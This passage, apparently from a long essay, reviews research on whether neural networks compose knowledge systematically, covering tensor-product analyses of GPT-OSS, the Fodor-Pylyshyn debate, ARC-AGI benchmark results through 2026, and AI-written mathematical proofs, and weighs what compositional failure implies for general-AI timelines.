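The next experiments used seven language models, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to models released in 2025 with up to 27 billion weights. Language models don't have a single vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues studied the vector for the full stop at the end, which can include information from all the text before it. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then replaced the vector with a tensor product code.

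For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction stayed perfect in all seven models. For sentences with more varied grammar, the codes worked well only when the roles were word positions. Roles based on grammar did worse, which suggests that the full stop mainly stores word order.

These results show what the vectors contain, but the network reading them was new, so the language models themselves might not use the same structure. To test this, the researchers studied one of the seven models, GPT-OSS-20b, on six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and changing sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. At all 25 layers, they replaced every vector that depended on the particular problem, then let the model write its answer.

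It did almost as well as before. The largest average loss was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. Under the best codes, each token's vector stores that token and all the earlier ones, with roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter of list *x*".

### Moving "clever"

If these codes describe what the network uses, researchers should be able to change one part of a sentence without changing the rest. McCoy and colleagues turn "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer" by subtracting the code for "clever" as the subject's adjective and adding the code for "clever" as the object's adjective. GPT-OSS then responds as it would to the second sentence. The table gives the success rates for several kinds of edit.

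| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a sum (3 becomes 8 in −2 + 3 × −4) | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase like "near the actor" from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
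| Average of all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

Editing a word's vector was usually enough to replace that word. Moving a word worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of later words, so information about structure seems to be spread across the sentence.

The edits might simply have been changing a word's place in a numbered sequence. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of sentences like these:

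- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the last noun takes it from fifth place to eighth. But the change in its grammatical role differs between the two, so an edit designed for one sentence should fail on the other if the network relies on grammar. With prepositional phrases, edits used on the wrong sentence almost always failed. With relative clauses, they sometimes worked, in one case 61% of the time, compared with 100% on the right sentence. GPT-OSS therefore relies on grammatical structure in these tasks, but it probably also uses word order to some extent.

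### Is "cats as subject" made of parts?

A network could pass all these tests with a separate, unrelated vector for each word in each role, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". It would then be like Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine, which has one unit for "A and B" and another for "A".

McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some word-role pairs out of the examples used to fit the tensor product model. If the network builds its vectors from reusable parts, the model can infer a missing pair from examples of the word in other roles and of other words in that role. Otherwise, even a model that fit all the other pairs perfectly could only match the *n* leftover words to the *n* leftover roles at random, with a 1 in *n*! chance of getting them all right (1 in 6 for three missing pairs).

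The fitted models did clearly better than this on all seven language models, on 11 of the 12 combinations of small network and task, and on five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. The researchers strengthened this result with a control experiment, in which they built one network that used tensor product codes and another with a random, unrelated vector for each pair. DISCOVER closely matched both networks when it was fitted on every pair, but when some pairs were missing, it succeeded only on the network that used tensor products.

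This is the best evidence so far that trained networks have the reusable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn said they lacked. It is much stronger evidence than a high benchmark score, which measures only behaviour.

### Where the approximation fails

The clearest failure is in arithmetic, where the fitted model got 43% of the sums right in a preliminary test with two missing pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-OSS may represent numbers in some other way, or the chosen roles may have been wrong.

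Success on missing pairs also often depended on a penalty that discouraged the fitted model from using more numbers per word or role than it needed. In three language models, accuracy on examples with five missing pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. The penalty is reasonable because a fitted model with enough numbers can give every pair its own code and fit the examples without finding any shared parts. But the structure was therefore not obvious from a good fit alone.

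The method also requires researchers to guess the roles in advance, which is much easier for a short program than for a conversation. A successful guess might include distinctions between roles that the network doesn't store, because the fitted model can ignore unnecessary ones. A simple program could completely solve all six of GPT-OSS's tasks. The formula replaces only the vectors for the problem, so the network still computes the answer from them by some unknown process.

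The network had already seen the missing pairs, although they were new to the fitted model. A network that has read "hedgehog" as both subject and object may build its representations of the two uses from shared parts, yet still fail when a word it has only read as a subject appears as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this is how networks can have compositional representations and still do badly on COGS. Training may lead a network to form compositional representations of the combinations it has seen without preparing it for new ones.

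### Two attention heads that copy

To explain how a network gets an answer, researchers also have to study what it does with its vectors. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, did this for copying. If a sequence contains A B C and later A B, the network should predict C. A small transformer with two layers, each containing one attention head (a unit that decides which earlier tokens to draw on), learned to do it in two steps:

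1. In the first layer, each token draws on the one before it, so C's vector now records that it came after B.
2. In the second layer, the latest B looks for a token whose vector records that it came after B. It finds C, which becomes the prediction.

The first head works by position and the second by matching tokens. Neither could copy alone, and a transformer with only one layer never learned the rule. The two-layer network at first learned only which symbols were common. Then its errors fell abruptly, even on repeated segments of 25 symbols, which were longer than the 10 to 19 symbols used in training. At the same point in training, the first head's output began to match the input that the second head uses to find matching tokens.

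This is close to what Marcus called an operation over variables, because the same two steps work whatever B and C are. Unlike Marcus's networks, which had separate weights for each digit, this one uses the same weights at every position. But the test used the same 64 symbols as training, though in different proportions, so it doesn't show whether the network could copy a symbol it had never seen.

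Song and colleagues also report signs of similar cooperation between early and late layers in pretrained language models with up to 70 billion weights. McCoy and colleagues cite several other studies that found partly symbolic processing in networks, including *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang and colleagues, 2025).

### Predicting which combinations will fail

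If a network's success depends on how it represents combinations, the representations should also help to predict its mistakes. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a measure called homomorphism error. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way things combine. If Φ(*e*) is the network's vector for an expression *e*, there should be some rule ⋆ for combining vectors such that

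Φ(jump twice) ≈ Φ(jump) ⋆ Φ(twice).

The error is the average distance between the two sides after a small model has learned the best rule it can. An and Du trained small transformers on a language like SCAN and inserted meaningless words into the training commands, as in "foo jump bar thrice". As they added more, the error for modifiers like "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve relating accuracy to this error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Training the networks to keep the error low also improved accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount.

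However, a low error on this measure is weak evidence that the network itself has combined the meanings. An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice" in that command. In the version used for training, the small model receives both vectors, so it could get the right answer for any network by averaging them. The extra training may have helped for another reason, such as making the vectors more stable.

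Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, predict which particular combinations a network will get wrong. Networks store more features than their vectors have numbers, so many features have to share directions. When two overlapping features are active together, each can distort the other, much like the intrusion in Smolensky's codes when role vectors overlap. For a set *S* of features with directions *a*, the interference is

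CI = maxᵢ (1/|*S*|) Σ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|, summed over *j* ≠ *i*.

Two features at right angles have an interference of 0, and two that are 60 degrees apart have an interference of 0.5/2 = 0.25.

One of their tests used two-hop questions such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" The researchers took one vector from a question about the author of *1984* and another from a question about George Orwell's birth year, and measured the interference between them, meaning how much they overlapped. They used only questions where the model knew both facts. When they grouped the questions by interference, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855. They found the same pattern in two other language models and in small transformers trained on SCAN.

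It also appeared when models had to recall facts in other languages, except for Chinese in a Qwen model. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model may store facts directly in Chinese, so it doesn't have to combine a fact with a language.

The predictions are impressive because they don't require running the model on the combined question, but they are still correlations. The model might have learned two facts poorly, which could cause both their overlap and the mistake. The SCAN experiments ruled out command length and how often words occurred together as explanations. A more direct test would move two features apart inside a network and check whether it then combined them correctly.

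### Do these networks implement symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, as a computer's electronics do. GPT-OSS fits much of that description on the six tasks, because it represents sentences with reusable parts and its answers depend on how those parts are arranged.

Fodor and McLaughlin's stricter definition excludes this representation, because the vector for "clever" is not written out anywhere inside the vector for the sentence. Moving "clever" changes every number in the vectors that the researchers edit. Fodor and McLaughlin could still argue that the whole vector, not its supposed parts, causes the network's behavior, but the edits show that the vector's effects depend on which word fills which role. Symbolic theories were supposed to explain this kind of regularity, so requiring a separate copy of each part seems to add little.

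The interference results are harder to reconcile with a strict symbolic account. A computer doesn't make more mistakes when it combines two symbols with similar codes. If overlap between codes causes the network's errors, its operations depend on more than the structure of its symbols. Someone who favors the symbolic account could call this a hardware fault, but the fault would affect ordinary use.

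### Are symbols unnecessary?

Other researchers hold that neural networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind. McCoy and colleagues quote one version, which calls symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". On GPT-OSS's tasks, a symbolic description was much more reliable than that, predicting the effects of edits about nine times out of ten. Nobody designed GPT-OSS to use tensor product codes, so it must have learned them in training.

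This evidence doesn't cover everything a language model does. Choosing a natural phrase or judging whether a joke works may depend on many small statistical tendencies that don't divide neatly into words and roles. The claim that networks work without symbols is more plausible for these tasks, but DISCOVER has not tested it there.

Griffiths and colleagues take a middle position. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system has to solve (the computational level) and the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level). Their argument is roughly:

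1. People's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly was once strong evidence that human thinking uses symbols.
2. Neural networks now show similar abilities when researchers judge them by the same standards.
3. These abilities are therefore no longer good evidence that human mental processes are symbolic.
4. But networks learn them from language and computer code, which symbolic systems produce, so symbols still help to describe the problem that both people and networks have to solve.

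The step from 2 to 3 assumes that the networks succeed without using symbols themselves. If they contain symbolic structure, their success can't show that symbols are unnecessary. The GPT-OSS results weaken the argument in this way, at least for the tasks tested. Griffiths and colleagues, who include McCoy, had left this possibility open. They expected networks to lie somewhere between implementing symbolic systems and doing without symbols, and called for research on the networks' internal workings to find out where.

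### Approximate symbols

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks contain "neural symbols", which behave only approximately like symbols. They call this view limitivism, because on this view networks approach a symbolic system in some limit. One reason they give is that their edits worked only 90.3% of the time. Another is that, in the full-stop experiment, the separate network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from GPT-OSS's real vectors but, oddly, 96% from the tensor product codes. They infer that the real vectors contain the same structure in a noisier form, and that the formula reduces the noise.

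This interpretation fits the findings better than the other three, but neither result requires it. Some edits may have failed because the researchers guessed the roles wrongly, not because the network's symbols are imprecise. The real vectors also carry information that helps GPT-OSS predict the next word, which could amount to noise for a network that only has to reconstruct a sentence. In that case, GPT-OSS could have exact symbols mixed with other information. McCoy and colleagues also leave open whether the limit involves more training, larger networks, less noise or something else, which makes their view hard to test.

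The most useful experiment would remove the deviations from exact symbols and measure the effect on the network's performance. If performance improves, the deviations are probably noise, and it would be reasonable to say that the network implements symbols imperfectly. If the network gets worse at judging meaning or context, the deviations are part of how it works, and a purely symbolic description would leave out something important.

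### Does this explain why a network becomes systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds have to be systematic. DISCOVER doesn't answer this, because it describes networks that have finished training. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow.

The control experiment supports part of the 1988 argument. The network with a random, unrelated vector for every letter in every position copied more than 99% of new lists correctly. A network can therefore do this task with or without a systematic code, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said connectionism allows. Ordinary training must somehow favor a systematic code, since almost all the networks that learned their own codes showed signs of one.

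When Song and colleagues limited the number of different segments that could repeat in training, networks given fewer than about 740 failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 training steps. With a small enough set, they memorized the segments instead. This fits the earlier finding that more varied training data help networks recombine what they know, probably because memorizing becomes harder as the number of combinations grows. This is only a partial answer to Chalmers's question about how networks reliably become systematic, because it applies only under certain conditions and doesn't make systematicity inevitable.

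Language models learn from text written by people who already use language systematically, and McCoy and colleagues accept that symbolic structure may emerge only from such data. If so, human systematicity partly explains the models' systematicity, and the models can't by themselves explain how people became systematic.

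## Does compositional failure bear on when general AI will arrive?

People who expect general AI to take decades sometimes cite failures like those on SCAN or the Tower of Hanoi. Their argument has four premises:

1. Neural networks do not compose what they know systematically.
2. Larger networks and more training will not fix this.
3. General AI needs systematic composition.
4. The remedy is a conceptual advance, and nobody is close to making it.

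Together, the four premises imply that general AI is a long way off, however much companies spend on computers, but that conclusion doesn't follow if any of them is false.

### Who believes what?

The papers that introduced SCAN, COGS and CFQ reported failures but made no forecast about general AI. Claims about the future come mostly from critics of scaling, the strategy of improving AI with larger networks, more data and more computing power.

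Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks don't generalize the way rules do. His 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" argued that scaling would not be enough. Its central passage, which he quoted again in Fortune in 2025, starts with "There are serious holes in the scaling argument." Also in 2025, he wrote in Communications of the ACM that networks' "generalizations tend to break down" outside the kind of data they were trained on.

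Marcus came closer to giving a date after Apple's puzzle study in June 2025. In a passage repeated in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he expected language models to remain useful "at least for the next decade", but thought that anyone who saw them as a direct route to transformative general AI was "kidding themselves". This forecast is about language models and doesn't include an estimate of how long another approach would take.

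Marcus prefers neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with symbolic programs, and he no longer describes it as far off. In May, he posted that "Neurosymbolic AI is saving deep learning from hitting the wall" (Marcus, 2026). According to the organizers' summary of *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (Antithesis, 2026), he still believes that pure language models will not reach general AI, but he also says the big AI companies have quietly begun to adopt symbolic methods. If they are already using these methods, the limits he sees in pure language models are no reason to expect a long delay.

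François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles in 2019, doubted in a 2024 interview that scaling up language models would be enough to solve them, though he called this an empirical question. Chollet (2025) wrote in the abstract of *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he expects progress to come from systems that work out their own solutions to new problems, as programmers do. His objection is to pretraining, so it leaves open what other kinds of training might achieve.

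Other researchers reject one premise or another. Griffiths and colleagues, who include SCAN's co-author Brenden Lake, think that language models now compose better partly because of scale. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) argues that the usual training method for reasoning models, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, works because it produces compositional generalization. Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, deny that models need a conceptual advance. They wrote in April that models "are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities".

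None of these people seems to defend the whole argument. Its four premises come from different people, not all of whom would accept the conclusion that general AI is far off.

### A recombination test that models solved

The claim that networks don't compose systematically is at least partly true. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, note that language models often succeed by matching patterns, which other research has linked to failures on new combinations. They also warn that many experiments give a network several ways to succeed, such as exploiting repeated structure in the task, which makes its accuracy hard to interpret.

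To judge whether training will fix compositional failure, a forecaster needs to see how scores change across generations of models. ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of benchmarks, has such a record for recent leading models, while SCAN and COGS do not. Its creators also designed it to measure the distance to general AI.

Each task in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, one pair might show closed shapes taking on the colour of a square in the corner, and another might show open shapes falling to the bottom. The test grid could contain both kinds of shape and a new colour. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, though solvers get two attempts. Every task has its own rule, but the rules draw on a common set of operations, such as moving, filling and recolouring.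 ARC-AGI-2 has more tasks with several steps or with rules that depend on context.

In November 2025, a hybrid system seemed to confirm that networks needed symbolic help. Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, built it on the language model Grok 4 as follows:

1. A program, with some help from a language model, identifies the objects in each grid.
2. The language model suggests operations from a fixed list of 22.
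3. The system keeps the suggestions that recur across the examples.
4. It gives these to the language model as a hint for solving the test grid.

On ARC-AGI-2, this raised Grok 4's score from 16.0% to 24.4%, and combining the system with another solver raised it to 30.8%. The best unaided language model in the comparison, GPT-5 Pro, scored 18.3%, and a panel of people scored 100%. Das and colleagues concluded that purely neural systems cannot reliably handle new combinations.

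Seven months later, the general model Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%. The two tests may have used different puzzles, but that could hardly explain a gap of almost 60 points.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small games. Players receive no instructions, so they have to explore, find out how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the blogger ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The table adds later results published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks.

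| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 18.3% | – |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.43% |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
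| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to almost 100% within six months of its release. This is strong evidence against the premise that scale and training will not help. It doesn't refute Chollet's narrower claim about pretraining, because the high-scoring models also had other training and could reason before they acted.

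The organizers had predicted that an AI might eventually solve the games but would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The report describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which the best models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood how a game works.

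Astra's notes suggest how it kept track of the rules. For one game it invented a shorthand and wrote plans like "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for mechanisms of different colours. In another setup, where it could run code, it started a maze game by writing a navigation program, then wrote others for combat and for moving guards. Much of this composition therefore took place in written symbols and programs, as with the recursive harness.

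The score also depended on the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, and 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The 99.95% in the table evidently comes from this second harness, and some of the other scores may too. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

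Success on one version doesn't guarantee success on the next. In the table, Sonnet and Inkling score almost the same on the still grids but about 70 points apart on the games. Being able to combine rules in a picture apparently isn't enough for combining rules that the model has to discover by acting.

### Did the 2026 proofs require composition?

Unlike ARC's small, artificial puzzles, mathematical research is real intellectual work, and a proof has to combine many steps that build on earlier ones. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table.

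For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many such products, but mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant. The new proofs show that the permanent has no similar shortcut. By Anthropic's result, any method that uses only additions and multiplications to compute the permanent of a table with *n* rows needs at least 2 to the power of about (log *n*)^(4/3) steps, a number that eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*.

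The proofs reuse old tools. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a method by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. It settles one case by a rank argument, which counts independent rows or columns, and the other by diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from the first item on a list in one respect, from the second in another, and so on, so that it matches none of them. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but says the compression step before it in both proofs is highly nontrivial.

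Experts differ on how new the result is. Cambridge researcher Tom Gur says the work goes far beyond previous techniques, according to Zhang Jiaxin's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *New Scientist*. He could be right even if the work uses old tools, since the difficulty may lie in combining them.

An earlier OpenAI result is easier to take apart. Mathematicians had long asked how many colours it takes to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. They knew that the answer was at least five. OpenAI's proof that it is at least six has two steps:

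1. If five colours were enough, there would also be a five-colouring of a more regular kind, called weakly measurable.
2. No such colouring exists.

Gasarch (2026) points out in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before. But using a weaker version of them to settle the question for all colourings was new. Gasarch had expected a cleverer computer search for a larger example. This proof recombines known ideas and also adds something to them.

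Contamination can't explain these results, because nobody had published the proofs. At least some AI systems can therefore combine known steps in long, useful sequences that are new to everyone.

However, they don't do so reliably. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, but its system had solved under 10% of the problems it was given (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). The solutions are an extraordinary result for mathematics, but they aren't evidence of systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, which would require a system that can prove one theorem to be able to prove theorems with closely related structures too.

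Proof checkers also help a great deal. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of the formal language Lean. At one error per million lines, a proof that long would contain about 17 errors. Lean checks every line, so a system can find its mistakes and try again.

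Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it brings general AI much closer. Marcus argues that Alpöge guided the work for months, that it depended on Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and that medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the work of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but had few uses outside the game.

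Other results reportedly involved less human guidance. Anthropic credits an internal version of Claude with finding the VP ≠ VNP proof, writing the paper and translating the proof into Lean. Aaronson also quotes three computer scientists who solved a decades-old problem about connecting the points of a network with the smallest total weight. They say that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

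Marcus's point about Lean is stronger, because a business plan is much harder to check than a proof. It implies limits on where these methods will work, but not that progress will stop. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus had allowed that OpenAI's system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or might be a trick that works only where computers can check the answers. OpenAI had not described its methods in enough detail to tell.

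Critics could object that AI still only rearranges what people have already invented. That objection is about inventing new parts, whereas SCAN and COGS test the recombination of familiar ones. Fortnow and one of his readers disagree about whether AI can make this kind of invention in mathematics. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime, by person or machine, that P ≠ NP, a conjecture which implies that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast method of solution. He compares using language models to prove it to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. A commenter replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that other problems had looked just as hopeless before new techniques appeared. People have not proved P ≠ NP either, so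 a machine that fails to prove it has so far done no worse than they have.

### How much systematicity does general AI need?

The answer depends partly on what counts as general AI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. By that definition, a system that needs thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from ten is not general AI, even if it ends up performing the skill just as well. Systematic composition is then nearly a requirement, because recombining old knowledge is one of the main ways to learn from few examples.

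Under the looser definition, general AI has to do most of the intellectual work that people do, but it doesn't have to be efficient. A company could then make up for a model's poor recombination with extra data, longer reasoning, a harness or thousands of failed attempts, if it can afford them.

Some current systems are expensive compared with people. Testing Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the better harness cost $18,817. The test used only some of the 135 games, so it cost more than $139 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

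### A barrier, a cost or neither?

Compositional failure could stop progress until researchers find a new idea, it could require extra data and training for each new domain, or it might no longer matter in practice. The table shows what we would expect to see in each case.

| | Barrier | Cost | No longer matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of more computing power | Little or none on new combinations | Steady gains, but smaller than they could be | Gains that carry over to new domains |
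| Pace of progress | A plateau | Fast where data and checking are cheap, slower elsewhere | Depends on other limits |
| Evidence for it | Scores that stay flat over several generations of models | Large gains from targeted training, with little transfer | Success in new domains without special training |
| Evidence against it | Rapid gains on new combinations | Broad transfer at no extra cost | Similar tasks with very different scores |

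The results of 2026 are evidence against the barrier claim. If progress on new combinations had stopped, scores on ARC-AGI-3 would not have risen from under 1% to 100%, and the proofs would be very surprising. Harnesses and proof checkers are arguably symbolic, so pure networks may still face a barrier, but that would not delay general AI if companies can use those tools anyway.

Zhang and colleagues argue that unless systems can combine the separate lessons they learn, "scaling will have slower returns than it should". Each new domain would then need its own training data, even when a model can already perform every step involved.

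The arithmetic is the same as for verbs and modifiers. If useful work consists of applying 20 strategies, such as ranking or summarizing, to 50 subjects, a model that has to practise every pairing needs 1,000 sets of training tasks, while a model that can recombine needs about 70.

Whether this matters for timelines depends on how fast the available training grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* every year, and poor composition makes training *k* times as expensive, the delay in years is

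log *k* / log *g*.

With *k* = 14, general AI would arrive about two years later if training resources quadruple every year, and about four years later if they double. The delay is much longer if tasks have many parts that vary independently. With ten parts and ten options for each, a model would need 10¹⁰ sets of training tasks instead of 100, a delay of more than 13 years even if resources quadruple every year. A large enough training requirement is a barrier for practical purposes. These figures assume a model that cannot recombine anything, so they are upper limits for real models.

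Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest that learning a good strategy can take a lot of training. Practice on short tasks did little to improve their stronger model's performance on harder benchmarks. A larger improvement took about 9,500 practice runs on tasks designed to match those benchmarks, and the gains were uneven. One score rose from 51.4 to 82.0, while another, on a test of searching through documents, went from 64.8 to 64.9. However, the trained model used about half as many tokens, so learning a good strategy once reduced the computation needed for later tasks.

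Poor recombination may also be one reason that language models need so much data. Griffiths and colleagues note that models trained on about as many words as a person encounters have a much less impressive command of language, though this could have other causes.

Mathematics fits the same pattern. Progress has been fastest where a program can check each answer, which makes practice easier. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the same methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. If so, training data could quickly become easier to produce in other domains too, because AI would help to produce it, as Claude did for Zhang and colleagues.

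The fall in Astra's score from 99.9% to 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes, and the gap between Sonnet and Inkling, are hard to reconcile with the claim that composition no longer matters. These observations are explained better if composition still makes tasks harder, by an amount that differs greatly between domains. The claim is plausible for some uses of the best models, since someone who wants a proof or a working program may not care how many attempts it took.

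### What a small benchmark tells a forecaster

A failure on SCAN or a similar test is real information about the network that failed, but how much it should change a forecast depends on how likely the same failure would be if general AI were close. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that general AI will arrive within ten years or later. If a small network has a 90% chance of failing the test in the first case and 95% in the second, the failure raises the probability of a later arrival from 50% to

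0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

Numbers like these are realistic for small networks. In 2026, small transformers still scored zero on SCAN's "jump" split, while much larger systems proved VP ≠ VNP that same year. Small networks can fail like this whether or not the leading systems are advancing quickly.

A failure by one of the best models would be more informative. If such a failure had a 30% chance of occurring with general AI less than ten years away and an 80% chance otherwise, observing it would raise the probability of a later arrival from 50% to 73%. Numbers like these would be reasonable if the model had room to reason and the usual tools, if the failure had persisted over several generations of models despite developers' efforts to fix it, and if it affected a skill that real work depends on. Leading models' scores of under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the first half of 2026 met some of these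 conditions, but it was too early to know whether the failure would last.

In 2022, Fortnow observed that machine learning seemed to fail at multiplying large numbers, a compositional task, and thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of an informal proof. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits failing to imagine that models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years. The failure at arithmetic was real, but it was a poor guide to how soon models would be able to do much harder mathematics.

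Success on a benchmark calls for the same caution. ARC Prize does not consider Astra general AI, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, while much human work has neither. A perfect score also means the benchmark can no longer measure how far the best models still have to go.
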